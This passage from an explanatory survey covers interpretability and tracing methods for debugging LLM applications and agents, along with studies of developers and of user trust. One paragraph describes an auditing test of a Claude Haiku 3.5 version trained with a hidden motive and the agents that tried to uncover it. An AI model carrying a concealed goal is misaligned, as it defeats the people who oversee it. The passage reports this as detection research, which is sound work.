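The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, mentioned a specific chronicle that the passage didn't name. During training, the reconstructions improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so a high fraction of variance explained doesn't mean that a particular sentence is true.

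Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a few rules for reading the descriptions:

- Look for themes rather than details. Claims about the general subject were more often true than names or quotations, and even false details were usually related to the subject.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens. Such claims were more likely to be true.
- Check any claim about the prompt against the prompt.
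- Confirm a hypothesis about the model by another method before relying on it.

In a test that deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

All this evidence concerns statements about the text, because anyone can check those. A statement such as "the model suspects that the user is Russian" is much harder to verify, and the rules may not work as well for it. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible from an activation even if the original model never inferred it. In the Russian case, the word swap, the counts across five conversations and the training data made the reading believable.

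A test with a known answer gives some idea of how often the readings lead to a cause. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to discover the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the readings and less than 3% of the time without them. The readings clearly helped, but most investigations still failed. When agents could search only the part of the training data that contained documents about the motive, they often found those documents almost at once, and the readings didn't help.

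### Who can use these methods

With a closed model, only the laboratory that made it can use these methods, and only the laboratory could have searched the training data in the Russian case.

Developers who use open-weight models have some free tools. In May 2025, Anthropic announced an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and the first models it supported included Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. According to its PyPI page, the library, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs, displays them in a browser, and lets users change the values of features to see how the output changes. It works only with models for which someone has already trained a set of replacement features. ADAG does not need such a set, and its researchers also ran it on Qwen3 32B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, presents work by EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other groups that replicates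 and extends the graph research. It also hosts a demonstration of natural language autoencoders for several open models, and Anthropic has released the trained autoencoders and the code.

Building a new autoencoder takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using one is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million generated tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical at around that scale. A developer would have to choose a few places to read, such as the end of the customer's message and the point just before the reply goes wrong.

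A developer whose application depends on a closed model can still run the failing prompt on an open one. If the open model makes the same mistake, its graph or readings may suggest a cause and an edit to test on the closed one.

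## Execution traces from agents and multi-step applications

A developer can record what an application did without having the model's weights. The lamp bot has mostly made one model call per reply, but many applications make several. They may search documents between calls and let the model use tools, such as a database lookup. An application in which the model chooses the next steps is usually called an agent. Its software assembles a new prompt for each call, so the developer may never have seen the prompt that led to a bad reply.

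### What a trace records

A useful trace records the assembled prompt, exact model version, settings and completion for each model call. For each search, it records the query, the passages returned and their similarity scores. For each tool call, it records the inputs, the result and whether the call succeeded. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a diagnostic system from Amazon that needs most of this, along with the model's reasoning. With a closed model, the only reasoning the trace can include is the summary the provider returns.

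Each record also has its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it, so the records form a tree. The record for one customer message might contain a search and a model call, and the model call might contain an order lookup that the model requested. To investigate a wrong reply, the developer can open the call that produced it, read its prompt, and trace each passage back to the step that supplied it. The tree shows what information a step received, but not whether the step used it.

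Failures are harder to diagnose when a log keeps only each step's output and not its input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems, including everything each step had received. They then had language models look for the step that caused each failure. A method that could search through the trace found that step in 30% of cases with the full record and in 19% without the inputs.

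### A stale page and an ignored instruction

Suppose the lamp shop moves its policies into documents that the bot searches before it answers. In October, the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. In November, a customer asks about a lamp bought 20 days ago, and the bot says they can return it within 30 days. The trace shows that the search returned three passages, none from the new policy and one from a page last edited in January that gives the limit as 30 days. The developer can find this fault in a minute by comparing the page with the current policy. The trace doesn't prove that the model took "30" from the page, but the page needs correcting either way.

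Now suppose the prompt includes "Outlet sales are final" and the bot still accepts the return of an outlet lamp. The trace shows that the sentence reached the model and that the order lookup identified the lamp as an outlet item. This rules out a failed search, a faulty template and a prompt that the software cut short. The error first appears in the completion from the final model call, but the trace doesn't explain why the model didn't follow the sentence. The customer's "I assume" may have outweighed it, or a worked example may have contradicted it. The developer still has to test these possibilities, but the trace provides the exact prompt to test them on.

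### The earliest step that contains the error

*TRACE* automates this search. A language model first turns a user's complaint into a statement of the form "expected X but got Y". It then reads the steps in reverse order and looks for the earliest one whose output contains the error but whose input does not. Later steps with the error in both input and output only passed it on.

The paper's main example is an invented finance assistant that checks a $45,000 consulting invoice. Company policy now requires a procurement review above $25,000, but the assistant's written procedure still gives the old threshold of $50,000. The assistant reads the procedure, checks the vendor, purchase order, contract and budget, and recommends ordinary approval. Every tool call succeeds, so error monitoring would miss the problem. Two database results even contain warnings that the procurement review is outstanding,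 which the assistant ignores because the procedure doesn't mention them. The rule selects the procedure lookup as the step to blame, because the user's request contained no threshold and the text the lookup returned contained the wrong one. Someone reading the trace might instead blame the steps that returned the warnings.

The rule is harder to apply to omissions, because a document the agent never opened doesn't appear in any step. For these, the system instructs the model to choose the earliest step at which the agent should have looked further, which is a matter of judgment. Another agent then reads the actual files before recommending a change, because a developer has to correct an outdated page but write a missing one. For faults in the knowledge base, the system chose correctly between these two fixes in 83% of cases when it read the files and 33% when it didn't.

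Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 60 synthetic conversations with planted faults. It ranked the right step first in 72.7% of them and among its top three in 85%. No whole number of conversations out of 60 gives 72.7%, so that figure may be an average over several runs or cover fewer conversations. In 82% of cases, the system recommended the right kind of change to the right file. This last figure, which the paper calls "fix effectiveness", measures agreement with the expected answer. The researchers don't report applying the changes and rerunning the agent.

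They also compared reading the whole trace at once with judging one step at a time. On ten long traces, the single reading found the right step in four and the step-by-step version in two, with about 16 times as many model calls. Zhao and colleagues argue that when a wrong threshold passes through several steps, each of them looks faulty on its own. This is plausible, but a difference of two traces could easily be chance, and larger tests have had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues also found that a single reading did better, by 28.1% to 16.7%. But *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.9% for a single reading and 27.2% for step-by-step judging, using the model GLM-5.2 on different traces.

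### One altered component

*Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) tests a way of locating faults in an application that builds a new prompt for each question. One model call selects four short instructions from a list of 16, another combines them into a prompt, and a third answers the question. If the answer is wrong, another call generates a criticism of it. An "attribution operator", which is also a language model, then divides the criticism among the selection, the combined prompt and the instructions.

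The researchers started with questions that the application had answered correctly and altered one component at a time. In 50 cases they made the application select an irrelevant instruction, in 50 they left a selected instruction out of the prompt, and in 50 they replaced an instruction with a harmful one. The operator identified 90% of the selection faults and 80% of each of the other two kinds. Its macro F1 was 0.84. F1 combines the share of faults that the operator found with the share of its diagnoses that were correct, and the macro average gives each kind of fault equal weight.

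This is a good result for a small open-weight model, but the test was fairly easy. It had only three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and each failure had a single planted fault. The paper's usual settings also include some randomness in the answers, so a few of the altered runs may have failed by chance.

### Accuracy by agent and by step

Who&When (2025), the best-known benchmark for locating faults, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, people labeled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of the reasoning models available at the time was generally below 10%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for newer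 models. The short traces in the table average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

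The models identify the right agent much more often than the right step, partly because one agent may act many times in a run. The scores for long traces are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably used 28 long traces. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in identifying steps would be a single trace. The comparison doesn't include the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2.

Deng and colleagues did better with a method that first maps which steps used information from which others. On all 184 traces, it named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. With the same model, the best of seven other methods found the right step in 43.5%. But most of the advantage disappears if answers within three steps of the right one count as correct. The method then scored 71.7%, compared with 68.5% for a single reading of the trace. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single reading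 did slightly better. A developer who is willing to read a few neighboring steps may not need the more elaborate method.

In one of the runs, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but another left it out of the comparison, so the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the step that failed. As with the lamp bot's ignored instruction, the diagnosis shows where the error occurred but not why the agent skipped a row it had been given.

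### Clues left by injected errors

A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only errors that turn success into failure, which gives the labels a firm causal basis. On 300 of the text traces, the method from Deng and colleagues named the right agent in 85.4% of multi-agent cases and the right step in 80.3% of all cases. Some of these traces have more than one accepted answer, which makes high scores easier to reach.

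Injected errors can also leave clues that real ones don't. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of one text-game agent in the benchmark. In 310 of them, the injected error was the last step with any recorded reasoning. Choosing that step therefore gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% by reading the trace. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning was added to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points. The clue is therefore mainly a problem for diagnostic tools trained on such data.

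Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced on their own. A simple classifier that saw the words of only one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two groups contain different kinds of task, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, *TRACE* and the attribution operator were tested only on injected errors, and their accuracy could be quite different on a developer's own failures.

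Zheng and colleagues argue that models can locate more faults than they report. They trained probes (simple classifiers) on the activations of small open-weight models. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the decisive step in 47.6% of short traces, while the model itself, when asked, found it in at most 14.3%. But only the probe had learned from labeled failures, so part of the gap may come from learning what labeled errors tend to look like. In Xu and Gao's tests on AFTraj, a probe scored 77.8% on injected errors and only 30.9% on natural ones.

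### Faults that involve several steps

Suppose the lamp bot's search returns the stale page, and a later step that should reject old pages lets it through. Correcting either step would prevent the bad reply. Under Who&When's definition, the search is responsible because it came earlier. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking step, because the run was still recoverable until that step failed. Their expert annotators disagreed fairly often before they discussed the cases. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that limitations of the benchmarks largely explain why models seemed so bad at identifying the cause.

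If the search returns two stale pages and either is enough to produce "30 days", correcting only one won't fix the answer, as with the two instructions that each kept postage out of the bot's replies. No step then meets Who&When's definition. The rule in *TRACE* still identifies one place where the error entered, so a developer who followed it would correct only one of the pages.

Models also have difficulty identifying every fault when there are several. On Aegis, a benchmark in which the model must name every faulty agent in a conversation, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set 20.7% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, compared with 49.2% for blaming every agent. Nath and colleagues' system can send criticism to several components after one failure, so it doesn't have to choose just one.

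### Replaying a changed step

When a language model reads a trace and names a cause, its diagnosis is itself an explanation that may be plausible but wrong. *TRACE* relies heavily on phrases in the agent's reasoning such as "According to the KB", but stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want researchers to restore the application to the point in question, change only what the diagnosis names, and let the run continue.

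For the lamp bot, the developer could replace the January page in the recorded search result with the October policy and rerun the final model call. They should run the call with each page enough times to separate the effect of the change from random variation. If the bot switches to 14 days, correcting the page is enough to fix this reply. If it still gives 30 days, the figure is probably coming from somewhere else.

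A replay can also change who appears to have said something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that placed the same wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or elsewhere, such as in user messages and tool results. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims appeared outside their own reasoning. An agent may therefore repeat an early mistake partly because it appears in the trace as the agent's own conclusion.

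Replay is harder when a step has changed something outside the conversation. If the bot has already issued a return label, editing the recorded messages doesn't cancel it, and later steps may find a label that doesn't fit the edited history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to start the replay before the bot issued the label.

Restoring an earlier state can also go wrong without any visible sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed script in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.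 All the runs still reached the same final result, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A developer should therefore compare an unedited replay with the original run as well as with other replays. A hosted model may not produce the same output each time, in which case the developer has to compare how often each result occurs.

Replay can only test the causes that someone proposes. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic agent rerun the system to check its candidates, it found the step that caused the failure in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% without reruns. The gain may have been small because the right step was often missing from the candidates. If replay rules out the suspected step, a developer can go back to the trace and test another.

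## Studies of developers debugging prompts

Developers can replay a step to test a cause only once they suspect one. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers want to know when they change a prompt inside a program, how they find out, and whether any tools help.

In 2024 the researchers interviewed 16 developers, about half of them graduate students and most of the rest software engineers. They asked the developers to imagine a system with a perfect record of every prompt and output, and to say what questions they would ask it. In spring 2025 the researchers watched 8 developers work on their own prompts, for 47 minutes on average, and added the questions that came up. The final list has 50 questions, which the researchers call information needs. Fifty developers, including the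 8 they had observed, then rated the list, and none of their suggestions led to a new entry. The researchers also compared the list with the features of 72 tools, 45 from research papers and 27 commercial or open-source products. They found 16 questions that none of the tools addressed.

Nine of the questions are about debugging. In the table, "frequent" means a developer always or often has the question, and "helpful" means a tool that answered it would be very or extremely helpful.

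| Question | Frequent | Helpful | Addressed by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt might have caused the behavior? | 88% | 85% | Yes |
| Which part of a change might have caused the behavior of one version? | 67% | 90% | No |
| Which part of a change might have caused the difference between two versions? | 83% | 86% | No |
| What does the model say the reason is? | 29% | 73% | Yes |
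| Which part of the source code might have caused the behavior? | 83% | 70% | No |
| Which example, context or input might have caused it? | 58% | 75% | No |
| Which model or settings should I use? | 28% | 36% | Yes |
| What should I change in the prompt? | 86% | 81% | Yes |
| What should I change in the code? | 55% | 53% | No |

These percentages leave out some of the least interested people. To stay short, the survey asked participants a question only if they had rated the broader task behind it as frequent or helpful. For debugging with a model's explanations, 24% rated the task frequent and 41% rated it helpful, so between 41% and 65% of participants should have seen the question about the model's reasons. If 73% of those wanted a tool for it, they make up only 30% to 47% of all participants. The same calculation for finding the faulty part of the prompt gives 58% to 85%. Developers therefore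 seem much more interested in finding the fault in the prompt than in the model's explanation of it, and the difference is larger than the one between 85% and 73%.

### What counts as an answer

The last column of the table uses a lenient standard, counting a question as addressed if a single tool had a feature related to it, even indirectly. The researchers judged this from papers and documentation without testing how good the answers were. Only 2 of the 72 tools helped to find the faulty part of a prompt, and 4 offered explanations from a model. Far more tools (28) suggested or made changes to the prompt, but a developer can accept a suggested rewrite without learning what was wrong with the original. The developers in the study did at least some of the work by hand for every question, even those that a tool addressed.

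The answer "no" is also limited, because it only describes this sample of 72 tools. The sample doesn't include ContextCite, which scores the sentences of a context, or Google's Sequence Salience, which lets a developer trace a bad restaurant recommendation to a faulty example. Either could help with the question about examples and context. A developer can also find out which part of a change caused a difference without a special tool. If the new version of the lamp bot's prompt has three edits, the developer can undo them one at a time and in pairs, rerunning the prompt each time.

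Participants gave several of their highest ratings to questions that an explanation can't answer. Everyone who rated the item wanted a tool that would identify the best version so far, and 90% wanted to know how two versions differ in behavior. The same share wanted to know whether their test examples were representative, which no tool could tell them. A developer needs a good set of test inputs to answer any of these questions.

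### How the observed developers worked

Four participants repeatedly looked for the faulty part of the prompt immediately after a run. When they found it, they did so by rereading the prompt or remembering what was in it. Developers also compared versions by hand. One switched back and forth between the old and new outputs in a code editor, another stacked two versions of a prompt in one file, and a third took screenshots of outputs and looked at them side by side.

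One developer, whose prompt classified financial data, also had the model explain each answer. Another was building an agent to play a video game and read the reasoning in the agent's execution traces. This second developer was the only one of the eight to use an outside tool to see what the model had received.

Some faults came from outside the prompt's wording. The game agent went wrong because the surrounding code included hidden levels in the description of the game. Attribution scores might have shown that this part of the input mattered, but the developer would still have had to find the code that put it there. A developer with a coding agent spent more than 55 minutes of the session trying to understand the code that assembled its prompt. Others lost track of which model or which version of the prompt they had run. Problems like these lead to the table's question about source code,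 and 83% of the people who rated that question said they often had it.

After an edit, the developers mostly judged the result by eye. Two tried their change on new inputs, and one ran a prompt several times to look for patterns. An interviewee who copied every version's scores into a spreadsheet by hand said this would be "insane" with 100 versions. Detecting a fall in failures from 40% to 20% takes 82 runs per version, far more than these habits provide, so developers may have kept some edits that did nothing and abandoned some that worked.

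The observations come from eight graduate students, recruited largely through a course on prompt engineering, so professional teams may be more systematic. But most of the students had worked as programmers for several years, and engineers at large companies described similar difficulties in the interviews.

### Ratings of explanation tools

Researchers who build explanation tools have mostly tested them by asking people for their opinions. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masks each token of a prompt in turn and colors it by how much the meaning of the output changes. The study used Llama-2, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users divide a prompt into whatever pieces they like, then estimates a Shapley value for each piece. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen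 and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which also uses Shapley values but automatically splits the input into parts a programmer would recognize, such as a task description or a constraint. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) combines a heatmap of the prompt with two displays of the model's internal state, and uses a second model to describe each display in plain language.

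| Study | Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 10 developers from industry | Rated explanations and shortened two prompts, in 20 minutes | Found the explanation reasonable in 42 of 50 cases |
| Boyle and colleagues | 4 experts, comparing explanations that 10 users had made | Chose the most helpful of three explanations | Preferred the users' explanations to two automatic methods in 64% of comparisons |
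| Vitale and colleagues | 37 people, 7 of them from industry | Rated six explanations each | Median rating of 4 out of 5 |
| Eidt and Feldhus | 18 computer science undergraduates | Rated three displays and answered questions about them | 95% to 100% correct, depending on experience |

None of these studies measured whether anyone repaired a prompt, and none included a group that worked without explanations. The ratings are mostly evidence of plausibility. Vitale and colleagues, for example, measured what they call faithfulness by asking participants whether the most highlighted parts mattered most to the output. Participants could only guess what the model relied on. If the lamp bot's heatmap highlighted the returns policy and not the customer's "I assume", they would probably rate it highly.

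An example from Dong and colleagues shows why an explanation that developers rate highly may not lead to a good edit. Participants had to shorten a prompt for a Python function, and said the explanations helped in 16 of 20 cases. One of them deleted phrases with low scores, including an instruction not to use augmented assignment (Python's shorthand for updating a variable, as in "x += 1"). A low score for that instruction could mean the model wasn't following it, or would have avoided the shorthand anyway. It doesn't mean the developer can do without the instruction. The paper doesn't report whether code from the shortened prompt still met the original requirements.

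Explanations of errors got lower ratings, with participants finding them helpful in 27 of 40 cases. In one example, the model had labeled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive, and the colors showed that "fun movie" had outweighed the rest of the sentence. Seven of the ten participants found this useful, though it is hard to see how they would use it to change the instructions.

The CafGa study comes a little closer to debugging, because one of its five tasks was modeled on the Sequence Salience case. On that task, the experts preferred the users' explanations in half of the comparisons and those from PartitionSHAP, an automatic method, in the other half. The 64% is an average over all five tasks, most of which involved understanding an answer to a question or the sentiment of a review. The ten people who made the explanations had mixed opinions of the tool. On a scale from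 1 to 7, the six with machine learning experience gave it 5.8 for helping them understand the model and 4.0, the neutral point, for wanting to use it frequently. The four novices gave it 6.3 for understanding and 3.3 for frequent use.

### Long prompts and confusing heatmaps

Scores for individual words seem to become hard to read very quickly as prompts get longer. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the explanation of a 33-word prompt got an average rating of 3.5, compared with 4.2 across all five prompts. One participant complained that long prompts made the results difficult to interpret, yet 33 words is only slightly longer than the lamp bot's original instructions. Undergraduates who used ELIA gave its heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in that study.

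Larger pieces help with this, and both Boyle and colleagues and Vitale and colleagues designed their tools around them. In one example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer who dislikes raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant sentences, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user made "signature and only dish" a separate piece, it got a high score. The tool also draws deletion and insertion curves, and its measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96 with the new pieces. This approach suits long prompts because the developer can start with whole sections and split only those that matter.

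One developer who tried PromptExp suggested that it show the outputs of the runs it already does with each token masked. Developers could then use the tool for quick ablations. They could see, for example, that deleting a phrase changed a wrong label to the right one, which they can't tell from color shading.

### Checks that don't depend on opinion

Vitale and colleagues also tested FeatureSHAP's scores without human participants. They inserted an irrelevant piece into each prompt, such as a requirement from a different programming task, and kept only the cases in which the output stayed exactly the same. The inserted piece should therefore score near zero. FeatureSHAP's median score was 0 for every model, and its averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.049, compared with roughly 0.15 to 0.19 for random scores. The test was fairly easy because FeatureSHAP scores a piece by how much the output changes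 without it, and the researchers had selected pieces whose removal from the full prompt changes nothing.

In a harder comparison using the requirements borrowed from other tasks, GPT-5 mini read each prompt and output and guessed the scores. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the average scores were close, ranging from 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP and from 0.014 to 0.031 for GPT-5 mini. A developer who only wants to find an obviously irrelevant instruction could save many runs by asking a second model. Neither method was tested on an instruction that looked relevant but had no effect, which would be a better test of what the extra runs are worth.

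Eidt and Feldhus tested comprehension with three multiple-choice questions about each display. Even the novices got 95% right, and Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the plain-language descriptions narrowed the gap between novices and experts. But everyone had the descriptions when answering, and the questions may just have been easy. Users also often relied on the person running the session to explain the displays. The results show that students could read the displays with some help, but not whether they could use them to correct a model's mistake.

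### Tests of diagnosis

A few experiments on coding agents did measure performance. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, had 10 software developers and 10 people in non-technical jobs diagnose failed runs of an agent based on GPT-4. Each participant saw three failures. One came with the raw execution trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a general-purpose model of the participant's choice, and one with a structured report containing a diagram, a written explanation and recommended fixes. The results for the developers were:

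| | Raw trace | With a general-purpose model's explanation | With the structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand the failure | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Accuracy in identifying the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Quality of the proposed fix, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

This is the most encouraging result for explanations of failures, and the middle column matters most to developers, who can already paste a trace into a chat model. But two experts rated the proposed fixes, and nobody ran them. The report had already recommended a fix, so participants could do well on that measure by repeating it. Also, 18 of the 32 failures Joshi collected were runs that hit a step limit, which the experiment sometimes set as low as one. The cause of such a failure is much easier to find than the reason a model ignored a sentence. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It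 attributes 43.8% of failures to planning in one place but lists only one planning failure among the 32 in another.

A clearer display can help even without a written explanation. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered ten questions about traces from real coding sessions. They got 95% right with the tool's visualization, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with ordinary terminal output, taking 99.7 seconds. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes an interactive debugger for software agents. One of the bugs used to test it resembles the faults that Liang and colleagues observed. In that bug, a tool call reported success although the agent's code change had never taken effect, and users of the debugger could see this because it displayed each change. Only five people in the debugger group took part in the bug-finding tasks, so the study gives little evidence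 about the size of the benefit. Participants in both experiments had to find or understand a fault, but not repair a prompt.

### Revising prompts with and without explanations

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) is the closest thing to a controlled trial of prompt repair, and the explanations in it may have done harm. Twenty people wrote a prompt to make GPT-4o label tweets about COVID on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, then revised it over at least four rounds without an answer key. Some were randomly assigned to see the model's explanation for each label, while the others saw only the labels. The model wrote explanations for both groups and the software hid them from one, so any difference between the groups should come from reading them.

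At the end, participants labeled a set of tweets themselves, and the researchers measured how well each version of the prompt matched those labels. Only 9 of the 20 people had improved on their first prompt. Seven of those nine had seen no explanations, and two had. With only 20 people in the study, a gap of this size could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that explanations hurt and no evidence that they help.

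He and colleagues had reason to expect little benefit from explanations, because judging a tweet's label takes less effort than also reading an explanation. This may not hold for a long support conversation, where the answer is harder to check. Nearly all the participants were students, few had labeled data with a language model before, and their task was to convey their own labeling preferences. A developer with a reproducible failure and a known correct answer has a more definite problem, and might get more from an explanation.

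No published trial appears to have tested whether explanations help developers fix prompts faster or better. The favorable results concern opinions, comprehension and diagnosis, which don't guarantee that a developer can fix the prompt.

### A trial that would answer the question

Studies of ordinary programming are good examples of how to study prompt debugging. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 103 people to different styles of error message and recorded whether they fixed a piece of code within three attempts and how long they took. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), participants used several debugging tools on several bugs. The researchers rotated the combinations so that seven people worked on each bug with each tool, which kept an easy bug from making one tool look better than another.

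For prompts, the researchers would first need a collection of real failures with known repairs. It should include an ignored instruction, a misleading example, an outdated document and a fault in the surrounding code, because explanations might help with only some of these. Professional developers would all get the same model, time limit and freedom to edit and rerun the prompt. Some would also get attribution scores or the model's own explanation, and the rest would get neither.

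Another group should get scores taken from a different prompt and adjusted to look equally convincing. People may do better simply because colored text makes them reread the prompt slowly, and only a comparison with uninformative scores can separate that effect from the value of the real scores. Running a method on a network with random weights is the same kind of check.

The main result should be how well each developer's final prompt performs on inputs the developer has never seen, with each input run several times. These should include inputs that the original prompt handled correctly, since a repair can break other replies. The researchers should also record how long each developer took, how many runs they used, and how often they declared a prompt fixed when it wasn't.

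Such a trial would have to be much larger than the studies above. If 40% of attempts to repair a prompt succeed without explanations and 60% succeed with them, each condition needs about 97 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 50 developers could supply these attempts if each worked on two prompts with explanations and two without, though the analysis would have to account for differences in skill. The researchers could also include some failures for which the explanation is known to be wrong, like the lamp bot's account of its 30-day policy, and measure how much time developers lose before they stop believing it.

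## Experiments on whether explanations help users judge when to trust an answer

The lamp bot's account of its 30-day policy can mislead customers as well as developers. Customers can't delete a line of the prompt and run it again, but they must still decide whether to act on a reply, which may come with reasons. Several experiments have put people in this position, with answers that were sometimes wrong, to see whether explanations helped them tell which answers were right.

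### Acceptance of right and wrong answers

Trust calibration means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, so measuring it takes two rates. Call r the share of right answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers that they accept. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, add a third measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the system is right a fraction q of the time, then

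false trust = (1 − q)w / [qr + (1 − q)w]

The table gives invented results for 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasive explanation | 45 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Informative explanation | 40 | 15 | 27% | 75% |

People accept 60 answers without an explanation and 90 with the persuasive explanation, but they are no better at telling which answers are right. With the informative explanation, they accept only 55 and are far better at telling which are right. If a survey asked people how much they trusted the system, the persuasive explanation would still rank first.

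False trust can also mislead if it is the only figure reported. Someone who accepts two right answers and rejects the other 98 has a false trust of zero but has rejected 48 right answers. False trust also depends on how often the system is right. If people still accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, as in the last row, but the system is right 95% of the time, false trust falls from 27% to about 2% although nobody's judgment has improved.

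### Eight exam problems and five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random from the full set.

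The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The second also saw R1's full stated reasoning, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning by another model, similar to those commercial providers now return. The fourth saw an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, a form of explanation Sarkar had also proposed.

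| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

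Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the figures fit this conclusion, since people who saw only arguments for the answer accepted more wrong answers than any other group, and people who saw both sides accepted the fewest.

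Compared with the answer alone, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. It improved calibration about as much as the two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against the answer. Like the two-sided explanation, the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Even the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

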